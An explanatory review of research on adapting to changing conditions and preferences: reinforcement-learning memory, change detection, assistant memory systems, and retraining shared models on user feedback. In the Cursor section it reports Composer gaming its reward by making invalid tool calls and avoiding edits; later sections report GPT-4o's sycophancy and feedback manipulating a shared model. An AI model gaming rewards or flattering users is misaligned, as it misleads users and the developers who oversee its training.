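A change often affects only part of what a system has learned. If a delivery robot finds one street closed, its travel times for the other streets are still right. In *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*, Maity, Modak and Toso (2026) therefore choose separately how much history to use for each part of a model. The parts are the average reward of each action in each situation and the probabilities of what happens next.

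For each part, the method starts with data from the current period and adds earlier periods one at a time, the most recent first. Each addition produces a new estimate with a margin of error. The method keeps adding periods as long as a single value fits within all the margins so far.

Maity and colleagues tested this on a simulated problem with 50 situations and four actions, or 200 combinations. At the start of each period, either four rewards and four sets of probabilities changed, or one of each. When four of each changed, the method lost 28.2% less reward over the last 40 periods than one that used the same length of history for every part, and when one of each changed, it lost 65.2% less. Using all past data gave steadily worse results as changes accumulated.

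The test favoured the method because all the changes fell within fixed groups that made up a fifth of the combinations, so most of the model never changed. The learner was also told when each period began, and it received random samples of every action in every situation, whatever policy it chose. A deployed assistant would have to detect the boundaries itself and explore by trying actions that might turn out worse. These conditions may explain a difference from bandit research, where Huang and colleagues restart all options at once because earlier experiments found no clear advantage in resetting only the affected ones.

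With this method, a shock to one part of the model leaves the history of the other parts intact. The affected part still loses its older data, because the search runs backwards in time and stops at the first period that doesn't fit, so it never reaches the accurate data from before the shock.

### Detecting change from a team's rewards

When several agents learn together, each one's rewards also depend on what the others are learning. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) tried to detect changes from the shared reward alone. In their simulation, a "speaker" sees the colour of a target and sends a message to a "listener", which must move to the target. The agents trained for 40,000 episodes. Halfway through, the researchers changed the reward so that the landmark farthest from the original target became the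 new target.

They compared three detectors on the same three training runs. Each used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of the last ten values with that of slightly earlier ones. One detector applied the test to the reward per episode, and another to an eight-episode moving average of that reward. Their own detector, Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), applied it to a measure of how sharply that moving average was changing.

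| Detector | Runs with an alarm after the change | Average delay, in episodes | Average alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1 of 3 | 18,424 | 0 |
| Moving average | 3 of 3 | 104 | 298 |
| PPR | 3 of 3 | 251 | 11 |

The raw-reward detector missed the change in two of its three runs and raised an alarm only near the end of training in the third. The moving-average detector raised a false alarm about every 67 episodes before the change. Random alarms at that rate would have come within 67 episodes of the change on average, so its delay of 104 episodes is no evidence that it detected anything. PPR raised a false alarm only about every 1,900 episodes, so its delay of 251 episodes does suggest a response to the change.

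Three runs are too few to estimate PPR's reliability, and its performance depended heavily on its settings. In a second scenario, where the landmarks changed colour, lengthening the moving average from eight episodes to ten increased the delay from 262 episodes to 1,100. Another change of setting stopped it from detecting anything. The researchers chose their final settings using the same runs.

PPR is also a poor guide to whether a change will last. It responds to sudden movement in the average reward, so a short shock could trigger it once at the start and again at the end.

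### Holding the policy fixed between updates

Most of these methods try to react to changes quickly. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a learner can do better by pausing its updates part of the time. Their learner divides time into intervals and, at the start of each, forecasts how valuable each action will be at the end. It then updates its policy towards that forecast for G steps and holds it fixed for the remaining H steps.

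Their main theorem limits the regret in each interval to the sum of three parts. The part from imperfect learning is

C × (1 − (1 − s)^G)/s + H × C × (1 − s)^G,

where C depends on the policy's initial error and s is the share of the error that each update removes. A longer pause increases this part, because the learner spends more time with an unfinished policy. The part from forecasting errors has a limit that doesn't depend on how the learner divides the interval. The remaining part measures how far conditions move.

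If conditions never change, the best choice under the theorem is not to pause. If they do change, the part of the bound for changing conditions is lowest with some pause. Another theorem gives an equation for the pause that minimizes an approximation to the whole bound. Lee's team assumes that the accumulated change grows no faster than exponentially, reasoning that real conditions rarely change too abruptly.

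The argument for pausing shows only that a pause can lower an upper limit on regret, which doesn't prove that regret itself is lower. Part of the bound adds up how far conditions have moved since the current phase began, and this distance resets to zero when the pause begins. Suppose conditions move by 1 unit per step for six steps. Without a pause, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. With three steps of updating and three of pausing, it is (0 + 1 + 2) + (0 + 1 + 2) = 6. Four steps of updating and two of pausing give 7, as do two of updating and four of pausing. This part of the bound depends on where the learner divides the interval, and swapping the updating and pausing phases would not change it.

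The experiments used three environments. In a grid world where the goal moved at step 10,000, a learner that forecast the value of its actions found the best route again soon after step 15,000, while an ordinary learner failed to find it. This result tests forecasting but not pausing updates. The other two environments were simulated robots, a swimmer and a running "half-cheetah", whose rewards kept changing. In most settings, the forecasting learner earned more than a standard algorithm. Updating all the time did not always earn the forecasting learner the most reward. This is the only direct evidence for pausing, and the error bars show just half a standard deviation across 36 combinations of settings.

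Lee and colleagues therefore give some reason not to update at every step, but little support for waiting until a shock passes. They didn't test a change that soon reversed, and their learner pauses its updates on a schedule fixed in advance, regardless of the data.

A pause between updates can even prolong the effect of a shock. Suppose an operator resets the length instruction every tenth evening to match that day's score. Only one in five two-day shocks will include a reset, but when one does, the wrong setting stays in place for nine or ten days after the shock. That averages 1.9 days with the wrong setting after each shock, compared with one day if the operator resets the instruction every evening. The ten-day schedule requires far fewer updates. To limit the harm from shocks, though, the operator should delay an update when the latest scores are unusual and check again before the next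 scheduled date.

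## One-off instructions and lasting preferences in assistants with memory

An assistant with memory has to decide separately for each user what to carry into later conversations, often from only a remark or two. After a conversation, a model writes notes about the user, and when the user comes back, the software puts the notes that seem relevant into the assistant's context. A user who wrote "shorter, please" on Monday may therefore get short answers on Friday without asking.

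When an assistant saves a user's remark to memory, the note helps if the remark expressed a standing preference, meaning one the user wants applied in future conversations. If it was a one-off instruction, perhaps because the user was reading on a train, the note makes later answers worse, and the user may not know why.

### Three questions about a new instruction

A new instruction raises three questions, and the answers can differ:

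- Must the assistant obey it now?
- Does it apply in future conversations?
- Does it replace an older wish?

| What the user says | Obey now? | Apply in future? | Replace an older wish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Find a wool scarf, it's a gift for a friend" | Yes | Only when shopping for that friend | No |
| "I've moved, here's my new address" | Yes | Yes | Yes, the old address |
| "Send this one to my hotel" | Yes | No | No |
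| "No chat, just the answer" (on a bad day) | Yes | Probably not | Not unless it keeps happening |
| "Stop emailing my clients" | Yes | Yes, until the user lifts it | Yes, the earlier permission |

Statistics on how long such wishes usually last can help to decide whether an instruction applies in future and whether it replaces an older wish. Whether the assistant must obey now depends instead on who gave the instruction and whether they had the authority to give it. For example, users can decide who receives emails from their own accounts, but a sentence hidden in a web page has no authority, however often it appears.

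An assistant should therefore follow an authorised instruction to stop without first testing whether the preference will last. In the earlier example, the operator did best by waiting until day 8 to respond to a jump in the daily score. An assistant that waited that long to stop emailing clients would send another week of emails against the user's instructions. If the user changed their mind the next morning, stopping for a day would still have been right. The assistant should also not resume until the user lifts the instruction or a time the user named arrives, because a few weeks of silence don't show that the user wants the emails to resume.

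The assistant doesn't need statistics to handle a new address either, because the user has given the reason for the change. If it chose the most common address in the order history, it would keep sending parcels to the old flat for as long as the user had lived there. The assistant also needs to record whom the gift was for, or it may start recommending scarves to a user who doesn't wear them.

Counting how often a user repeats a request helps distinguish a bad day from a lasting preference. If a user irritably tells the assistant to skip the small talk, it should do so at once, but one such remark is weak evidence of what the user will want next week. If the user says the same thing on six separate days, it is probably a standing preference.

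### Comparing a short average with a long one

Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, try to detect such changes with two averages. Their method, PAMU, works in five steps:

1. After each turn of the conversation, it measures tone, answer length, emotional tone, information density and formality.
2. For each of these, it averages the last few turns (a sliding window).
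3. It also keeps a slower exponential average, which gives some weight to all earlier turns.
4. It blends the two averages, turns the result into words such as "Length: brief", and adds them to the prompt.
5. It divides the difference between the two averages by √(variance of the window + variance of the slow average). If the result passes a threshold, the assistant can rewrite its prompt or reorganise its memory.

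The paper doesn't give the window length, the speed of the slow average or the threshold. To test the method on the running example, we assume that each day is one turn, the window covers three days, the slow average has a gain of 0.1, and the variances are those of ordinary noise. The table shows the average change signal from step 5.

| Day | Two-day shock of 4 | Lasting shift to 1 |
|---|---|---|
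| 1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

With a threshold of 3, the shock usually triggers an update and the shift almost never does. With a threshold of 1, the average signal for the shift passes the threshold on day 3, but the signal also passes it on about one ordinary day in six. The signal is high when recent turns differ from older ones, and it fades as the slow average catches up, even if the change is permanent. It therefore measures how large and recent a change is, which is weak evidence of whether the change will last.

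Longer averages would help distinguish the shift from the shock. With a 16-day window and a gain of 0.01, the difference between the averages peaks at 0.85 for the shift and 0.43 for the shock. The average shift would cross a threshold of 0.65 on day 13, and the average shock would stay below it, though noise would still cause some mistakes.

The measurements are also a problem. PAMU takes answer length and information density from the assistant's own answers, so when the assistant is told to be brief, its brief answers count as evidence that the user likes brevity. Emotional tone comes partly from the user's messages, so a user's bad mood can enter the prompt as a style to imitate.

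Sun and colleagues illustrate PAMU with a five-turn conversation. A user asks for something funny, then mentions a serious task and asks for more detail. PAMU updates on the third turn, and human judges rated the resulting answers 4.5 out of 5 for fit, against 2.2 without PAMU. But when the user asked for a thorough explanation of quantum computing, the assistant without PAMU gave another fun fact. It could have followed that instruction without any memory. The conversation also doesn't show that the user has stopped liking jokes.

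The main tests used LoCoMo, a set of 50 long conversations with questions about what people said and when. Sun and colleagues added PAMU to four memory systems and measured how closely the answers matched reference answers, using the F1 score (out of 100). With the model LLaMA-7B, F1 on questions about time rose from 17.6 to 23.2 for A-MEM, a system of linked notes, and from 11.1 to 17.5 for MemGPT, which moves information in and out of the model's context. On the other questions F1 changed little, and in one case it fell from 7.6 to 6.0.

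These questions test memory for facts, so a better score doesn't show that PAMU tracked anyone's preferences correctly. In a further test, the researchers replaced the changing preferences with a fixed average of the first five turns. For three of the four memory systems, more than half of the improvement remained, which means that much of it didn't come from detecting change.

### Storing beliefs with a scope and a status

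*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores conclusions about the user instead of notes such as "bought jasmine tea", which leave the assistant to work out what the purchase meant. Each record has four fields: a claim, the evidence for it, its scope (the situations where it applies) and its status, which is active, superseded or retracted. An order for oat milk can have the scope "this delivery only", so it doesn't affect next week's shopping. A superseded address stays on record, marked as out of date.

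These fields closely match the questions about future use and replacement. A separate language model, the writer, fills them in. It reads the conversation history and the current request, then passes only the relevant records to the assistant. These records typically total about 500 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 32,000 for the full history. The writer rebuilds the records from the history whenever the request or the history changes, so a misreading in one record won't necessarily affect later conversations.

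The researchers built 90 short test questions, ten for each condition, to see whether assistants use the fields correctly. When a user had replaced one preference with another, each of the two assistants tested followed the new one nine times out of ten. When a user had asked the assistant to forget a preference, the writer recorded the retraction all ten times, but one assistant respected it only once and the other twice.

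This is a failure to obey, since the record already contained the instruction. An operator could have the software delete withdrawn preferences before the assistant answers. Lu's team prefer to keep them, because an assistant with no record of a withdrawn preference can't recognise other ways of mentioning it. The operator could also withhold the record from the assistant and use it only to check finished answers.

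Scores on the gift questions were even worse, at zero and one out of ten, but the marking was at fault. In one example, a user says they have got into jasmine tea, then buys some as a birthday present for their sister. An assistant asked what the user should buy for themselves gets no credit for suggesting jasmine tea, even though the user said they liked it. The writer correctly noted the gift in all ten cases.

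### Retrieving the event that changed a preference

An assistant can also go wrong by retrieving an old preference and a new one with nothing connecting them. The system in *TRANSMEM* (2026) stores each change as a record of the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date. For example, it might record that a user who liked short solo workouts now prefers long group walks because they joined a hiking club.

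TransMem sorts messages by topic. If a message fits an established topic but mentions mostly new things, TransMem marks it as a candidate change. Once there are five candidates, a language model compares them with up to ten stored facts and writes a record for each change it finds. When the user asks a question, TransMem retrieves relevant facts and follows the change records connected to them, stopping when the records no longer seem relevant.

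The five candidate messages can be about different topics, so waiting for all five doesn't necessarily confirm any one change in preference. One remark on a bad day can produce a change record once four unrelated messages arrive. Each record includes the date the new preference began, but no date for when it might end.

The format is also a poor fit for instructions to stop doing something. GPT-4o judged 98.5% of a sample of 200 records valid. The three it rejected all described someone giving something up without a replacement, which the judging instructions counted as invalid. "Stop emailing my clients" has no replacement either, so an operator would need to store it elsewhere.

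### How the memory systems scored

Each system did better overall than the other memory systems in its own tests. PersonaMem and PersonaMem-v2 ask multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences develop over many conversations. VitaBench 2.0 has an assistant place orders and book travel, and PersonaBench asks for short written answers. All scores are out of 100, and scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable.

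| System and test | Answering model | Score | Best other memory system | Full history in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HabitusMem, PersonaMem-v2 | Qwen3.5-397B | 53.7 | 48.9 | 56.9 |
| HabitusMem, PersonaMem-v2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.4 | 43.8 | about 52.5 |
| HabitusMem, VitaBench 2.0 | Qwen3.5-397B | 32.9 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| HabitusMem, VitaBench 2.0 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.7 | 31.7 | 31.2 |
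| TransMem, PersonaMem (32,000 tokens) | Qwen3-8B | 56.8 | 53.1 | 45.5 |
| TransMem, PersonaMem (32,000 tokens) | Qwen3.5-27B | 69.3 | 64.4 | 65.1 |
| TransMem, PersonaMem (128,000 tokens) | Qwen3-8B | 48.0 | 46.3 | too long for the model |
| TransMem, PersonaMem (128,000 tokens) | Qwen3.5-27B | 64.7 | 61.6 | 59.6 |
| TransMem, PersonaBench | Qwen3-8B | 24.7 | 22.4 | not reported |
| TransMem, PersonaBench | Qwen3.5-27B | 30.4 | 28.4 | not reported |

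It is less clear that the new kinds of record caused the gains. Removing the evidence, scope and status fields lowered HabitusMem's accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 by only 1.3 to 1.9 points and had no significant effect on VitaBench with DeepSeek. The writer also read only about the first quarter of a typical history in the PersonaMem-v2 test, which could leave out later changes of mind. When Lu and colleagues gave it mostly recent messages instead, accuracy with Qwen fell by 3 points. Many of the answers may therefore depend on early statements, which would make this benchmark a weak test of how well a system tracks changing preferences.

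For TransMem, adding change records to ordinary facts raised accuracy by about 2 points on the longer histories. On questions about how a preference had changed over time, the larger model scored about 77 on both history lengths when given the full history, compared with 62 for TransMem. An operator may not need change records for such questions if the history fits in the prompt. But the full history takes far more processing and gave lower overall scores.

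### Forgetting only what has changed

A user who starts to want detailed explanations still wants the facts to be right. Discounting everything the assistant has learned about that user therefore wastes accurate data, as a full restart does. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) try to avoid this waste in a bandit that chooses which of several models' answers to show a user.

PEARL predicts the user's rating of each answer and keeps a measure of its uncertainty, which depends on how much it has learned about answers with similar features. It then shows the answer with the highest value of

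predicted rating + γ × ε × uncertainty,

where γ is a constant and ε is a running average of the prediction errors for that user. After each rating, the new ε is 0.3 times the old one plus 0.7 times the latest error. If ε was 0.1 and the next error is 0.5, ε rises to 0.38, so PEARL immediately becomes much more willing to try other answers.

Ordinary bandits of this kind only become more certain as data accumulate. PEARL also adds uncertainty when an error is larger than average for that user, but only for the combination of features in the answer that caused the error. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy calculate that if 5 of 128 independent features have changed, forgetting all 128 equally adds about 26 times as much uncertainty as necessary.

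One test of PEARL used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. After initial training, the ratings of half the users were reversed, so that the answers those users had liked most became the ones they liked least. After ten passes through the data, the average rating was 0.641 for PEARL, 0.616 for PEARL without selective forgetting, and 0.601 for a "greedy" learner that always showed the answer with the highest predicted rating. The best sliding-window method scored 0.560. When nobody's preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and the greedy learner 0.684, a difference that could be due to chance.

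A deployed assistant doesn't get ten passes through the same conversations. After one pass, PEARL led the greedy learner by only 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, a difference that could have been due to chance. When a quarter of users had their ratings reversed, the greedy learner led by 1.3 points. Reversing a user's ratings changes all of that user's preferences at once, so the test doesn't show what happens when only some of a user's preferences change.

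Another test used decelerating drift, in which preferences change quickly and then settle. The ratings of three quarters of the users moved towards their opposites over the first three passes and stayed there. The table shows average ratings over 20 runs with different random seeds.

| Pass | PEARL | Without selective forgetting | Greedy learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.627 | 0.664 |
| 3 | 0.595 | 0.589 | 0.603 |
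| 5 | 0.589 | 0.583 | 0.570 |
| 10 | 0.641 | 0.639 | 0.605 |

PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of the greedy learner, but only 0.2 points of that lead came from selective forgetting. The rest came from trying more answers when predictions were poor. The greedy learner was ahead while preferences were still changing, so a change that reversed after the third pass might have favoured it.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy left out drift that never ends, which they consider unrealistic because people's preferences settle after a transition. Many preferences do settle, but someone learning a language may want slightly harder texts every month for years.

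### Preferences that change back

None of these studies reports a separate result for preferences that change and then change back. PAMU's sample conversation ends soon after the preference changes. HabitusMem's test questions cover preferences that are replaced or withdrawn once, and PEARL's reversed ratings stay reversed.

PersonaMem contains some reversals. In one question that *TRANSMEM* analyses, a user likes travel, comes to dislike it under the pressure of planning trips, and then likes it again. TransMem chose the correct sequence, while a version without change records chose one that began with "loving" instead of "liking". The question tests whether an assistant can describe a reversal once it is over, but not whether the assistant should have stopped suggesting holidays while the user disliked travel.

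In a more useful test, the user would express a preference for two days and then drop it, and researchers would count how many later answers still follow it. They could repeat this with a lasting preference and count how many answers the assistant gives before adopting it.

### Asking the user

Many systems try to infer what a user wants instead of asking. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) describes a system that summarises product reviews and learns what each user cares about from a single score per summary. If a summary about durability scores below the user's usual level, the system gives durability less weight next time. The user doesn't have to answer a question, but a low score given on a bad day reduces the weight just as a real loss of interest would.

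Questions have a cost too, because they interrupt the user. Let p be the probability that a wish is a standing preference, G the gain from saving it if it is, B the loss from saving it if it isn't, and q the cost of asking. If the user's answer is reliable, asking earns pG − q on average. Saving without asking earns pG − (1 − p)B, and not saving earns nothing. Asking is therefore better than either guess if

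q < pG and q < (1 − p)B.

Suppose a user suddenly starts asking for short answers every day. As with the jump in the daily score, there is a 10% chance that the wish is a lasting one. Lasting wishes average 100 days and brief ones average two, and a correct note gains 1 unit a day. A note is easy to change, so making it and undoing it lose just 2 units each. G is 98 and B is 2, so asking the user is better than saving the note at once if the question loses less than 1.8 units.

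The assistant could also wait until the fifth day and save the note if the user is still asking for short answers. On average, waiting yields 9.3 units, while asking on the first day yields 9.8 minus the burden of the question. Asking is therefore better only if that burden is less than half a day's benefit. Waiting works well here because the user repeats the request every day and a wrong note does little harm.

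Asking is more valuable when a subject comes up rarely or a mistake is hard to undo. If someone orders a parcel every two months, the assistant would need most of a year to collect five pieces of evidence about a new address. If wrongly saving a wish lost 50 units instead of 2, and the assistant had to decide at once, asking would be worth up to 9.8 units. When told to stop, the assistant should stop first and then ask how long the instruction applies.

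An assistant that asked about every passing remark would soon annoy people. None of these memory studies measures that annoyance, although Chen and colleagues counted needless questions against their agent. An assistant can reduce the annoyance by waiting to ask until a note would first change something, such as the delivery address on an order. Instead of asking about minor wishes, it can save the note with an expiry date and show a short message with an undo button.

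## User feedback that retrains a model shared by everyone

A wrong note in an assistant's memory affects one user, but training a shared model's weights on feedback changes the answers everyone gets. The developer has far more data than any one user provides, so random noise is less of a problem. But even a large amount of feedback can mislead if it reflects a brief event or doesn't measure what users need.

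### Cursor's five-hour training loop

The code editor Cursor is a well-documented example. Users ask its Composer model to write or change code, and their reactions become training data. Jackson and colleagues describe a loop with five steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of the model, over billions of tokens of interactions.
2. Cursor's software turns these responses into numerical rewards for the model's actions.
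3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights to earn more reward, and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own coding benchmark, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, users get the new version.

The whole loop takes about five hours. It is kept short partly because the training method works best on user reactions to the version it is training. Once the weights change, older data describe reactions to answers the new version might not give.

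Cursor first used this approach for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the user will accept with probability p, a suggestion earns

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

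on average, so the model should make one only when p is above 25%. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to reject far fewer.

For Composer 1.5, Cursor measured the effect with A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users at the same time. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and waited 10.3% less time for an answer. Jackson and colleagues don't report margins of error or how long the tests ran, so these figures don't show whether the gains lasted.

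### Two rewards that the model exploited

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts earned no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

In the other case, part of the reward depended on the model's edits. The model got no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

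Waiting would not have solved either problem. A change-point test on the editing rate could have correctly detected a lasting shift, but the training loop had caused it. An operator who took the shift as evidence that users now preferred questions would have made the problem worse.

### What the loop would do with a two-day shock

Suppose the developers of a popular software library release a faulty version, and for two days users delete any code that calls it. The developers fix the fault on the third day, but two days is enough time for nine or ten rounds of training.

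If each round moves the model a tenth of the way towards what current users reward, ten rounds move it 65% of the way towards avoiding the library, and 23% remains ten rounds after the repair. If each round moves it only a hundredth of the way, the shock moves it 10%, but 9% remains two days after the repair. This is the same trade-off as with the learning rate K, and Cursor hasn't published how far each round moves the model. Recovery could also be slower than this, because a model that has almost stopped using the library gives users few chances to accept code that calls it.

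Jackson and colleagues say that their training signal is noisy and needs large batches. Averaging over many users removes differences that are independent from one user to the next, which protects the model from a few unusual users. But a shock affects many users in the same way, so a larger batch makes the model learn it more reliably. For example, suppose individual reactions have a standard deviation of 1 and a shock lowers the average reaction by 0.1. With 100 reactions, the standard error of the average is 0.1, as large as the shock's effect. With a million reactions, it is 0.001, one hundredth of the effect.

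Tests before release can stop a version that writes worse code in general. They would miss the new habit of avoiding one library unless some of the tasks needed that library. An A/B test during the two days would favour the new version, because both groups of users would be affected by the fault. Tests based on last month's conversations might block the update, but they could also block a good response to a lasting shift.

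Cursor has published nothing on how its loop handles short-lived changes. Jackson and colleagues don't describe any check on whether a change in feedback will last, or any rule for returning to an earlier version. Cursor may have such safeguards, but outsiders can't assess them.

Training less often on data from a longer period reduces the risk. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5*, the later model that Cursor built with SpaceXAI was trained on data that included trillions of tokens from developers' work with AI agents. If a collection like this covers a year, a two-day fault affects about 0.5% of it. But a model trained this way is slow to learn about permanent changes to a library.

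### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A sycophantic model flatters users and agrees with them when it shouldn't. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a short explanation the week after the release, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May 2025 with more detail.

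OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the balance between them shapes the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

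A small change in the balance can reverse what training encourages. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a plain one, while the ratings score it 2 points above. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's advantage is

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1.

With a weight of 0.3 on ratings, training slightly discourages flattery, and with a weight of 0.4 it encourages it. (These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI didn't publish the real weights.)

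Before release, the update did well in offline tests, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It chose to trust the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

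OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some volunteers try certain new versions before release
- give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

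### Biased feedback and short-lived feedback

Waiting for the approval to persist would not have prevented this mistake. A rating can be written as

rating = real value to the user + bias + noise.

Collecting more ratings reduces the noise in their average, and waiting lets a shock pass, but the bias toward flattering answers remains for as long as people enjoy flattery. If flattering answers are worth 0.2 less than plain ones but get ratings 0.3 higher, the bias is 0.5, and it could be just as large after a year as after a day.

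| Problem with the feedback | Do more users help? | Does waiting help? | What else helps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Yes | Yes, because more data arrive | More precise measurements |
| Shock | No, if it affects everyone | Yes, if the wait is long enough | Knowing the cause |
| Bias | No | No | Measuring something different |

In the break-even rule, bias affects g, the daily gain from an update. An operator who calculated g from these ratings would expect to gain 30 units over 100 days but would lose 20. When the signal is biased, the update does more harm the longer the change lasts.

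OpenAI's A/B tests were vulnerable to the same error because they measured the new version by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the training had already used ratings as a reward. A larger test with the same measures would mostly have produced a more precise estimate with the same bias.

OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer test might have revealed the problem if users tire of flattery and start to rate it badly, but neither report includes ratings over time. A longer test would be more useful if it measured a later outcome, such as whether users still thought the advice was good after a month.

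### When users thank the model for failing

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested the effect of training a model nightly on biased feedback. The models were small and meant to run on one user's device, but the training loop resembles Cursor's. In the main experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge had access to the true outcomes, the model's exam score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week.

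Kongsilp then used a judge that saw only the request and the user's reaction. The simulated users were sometimes polite about failures. One asked for a pair of loafers, got nothing, and thanked the assistant warmly for trying. The judge counted this as a success. In three of five runs, the model learned from one to three of these misjudged failures on the first night. Its score fell to 3 or below the next day and did not recover during the 14-day test.

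These runs show how a few bad examples can have lasting effects. The model stopped completing purchases, so it produced hardly any successes to learn from. But users kept thanking it for failures, so the test doesn't show whether it would have recovered if the misleading feedback had stopped.

A stricter judge, which accepted only clear verdicts, did better. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but those four had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 when the judge was given the outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage of examples caused the decline, since runs with even fewer had held up for two weeks in an earlier experiment.

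In another experiment, simulated customers asked for changes to bookings and orders but couldn't see the company's database. The judge correctly recognized their thanks, but 80% of the conversations it accepted had failed. Over 30 days, the success rate of a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 23% to 4%. It fell to 13% even when the judge was given the true outcomes, so biased feedback was not the only problem. With three runs per condition, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. Waiting longer would not fix the feedback, because users can't report failures they can't see.

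### How fast a model can change back

Another way to train on user feedback is to use what people write next. The method in Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, first calculates how likely the model was to produce each token of its answer. It then adds the user's next message to the model's context and calculates the same probabilities again. For each token, the training signal is

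log(probability with the user's message / probability without it).

For example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. With the complaint in its context, the model gives the unnecessary words a lower probability, and training makes them less likely in future.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations selected for useful feedback. In a standard comparison of answers, its win rate against a reference model rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly selected conversations raised the win rate only to 50.7% and lowered the model's score on hard maths and coding questions from 14.0 to 13.4.

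To test how quickly a model adapts, the researchers simulated a user who wanted short, casual answers. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% of the time after 200. Each update used 16 exchanges, so the model needed only about three updates to pass 85% and twelve or thirteen to pass 95%. In a separate test, the user's preference switched to its opposite after 250 exchanges, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned.

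A model that can quickly reverse what it has learned can also learn from a shock before the shock ends. If the user of a personal model has ten exchanges a day, a two-day shock produces 20 exchanges, enough for only one update. A widely used model can collect 50 exchanges in less than a second. An operator who wants to filter out shocks should therefore require the feedback to continue for a minimum number of days, because a minimum number of exchanges gives little protection.

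Fast reversal limits the harm if users soon ask for the opposite. But the simulated user commented on every answer, and real users often say nothing. When a user's next message is unrelated to the last answer, this method learns almost nothing from it. The researchers also found that a model kept earlier preferences while learning compatible new ones. Both properties are usually helpful, but they suggest that a habit learned during a shock could survive if nobody later complained about it. The experiments tested one switch between preferences, but not a brief change followed by a return.

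A shared model also has to learn whom a preference applies to. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message can imply several changes that suit different situations, or give no reliable basis for any lasting change. If phone users ask for shorter answers, a model that learns to be brief with everyone will annoy people on desktop computers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish sincere feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that feedback from a single user can leave lasting changes in a shared model.

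### Reactions to a new model

An update can itself cause a temporary change in feedback. Users may try a new version more often because it is new, or dislike it at first because they were used to the old one. Researchers call this a novelty effect if it fades as users get used to the change.

*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment in which users of a language-model service got an assistant with a more personal, relationship-like manner. The table shows the estimated effect on those users over 18 days.

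| Effect of the new persona | Days 1–6 | Days 7–12 | Days 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time in sessions | +9.3% | +6.4% | +2.6% |
| Rounds of chat | +16.2% | +56.0% | +47.9% |

The effect on time shrank, as a novelty effect would, while the effect on rounds of chat grew. An operator who stopped the test after six days would have overestimated the lasting effect on time and underestimated the lasting effect on rounds of chat.

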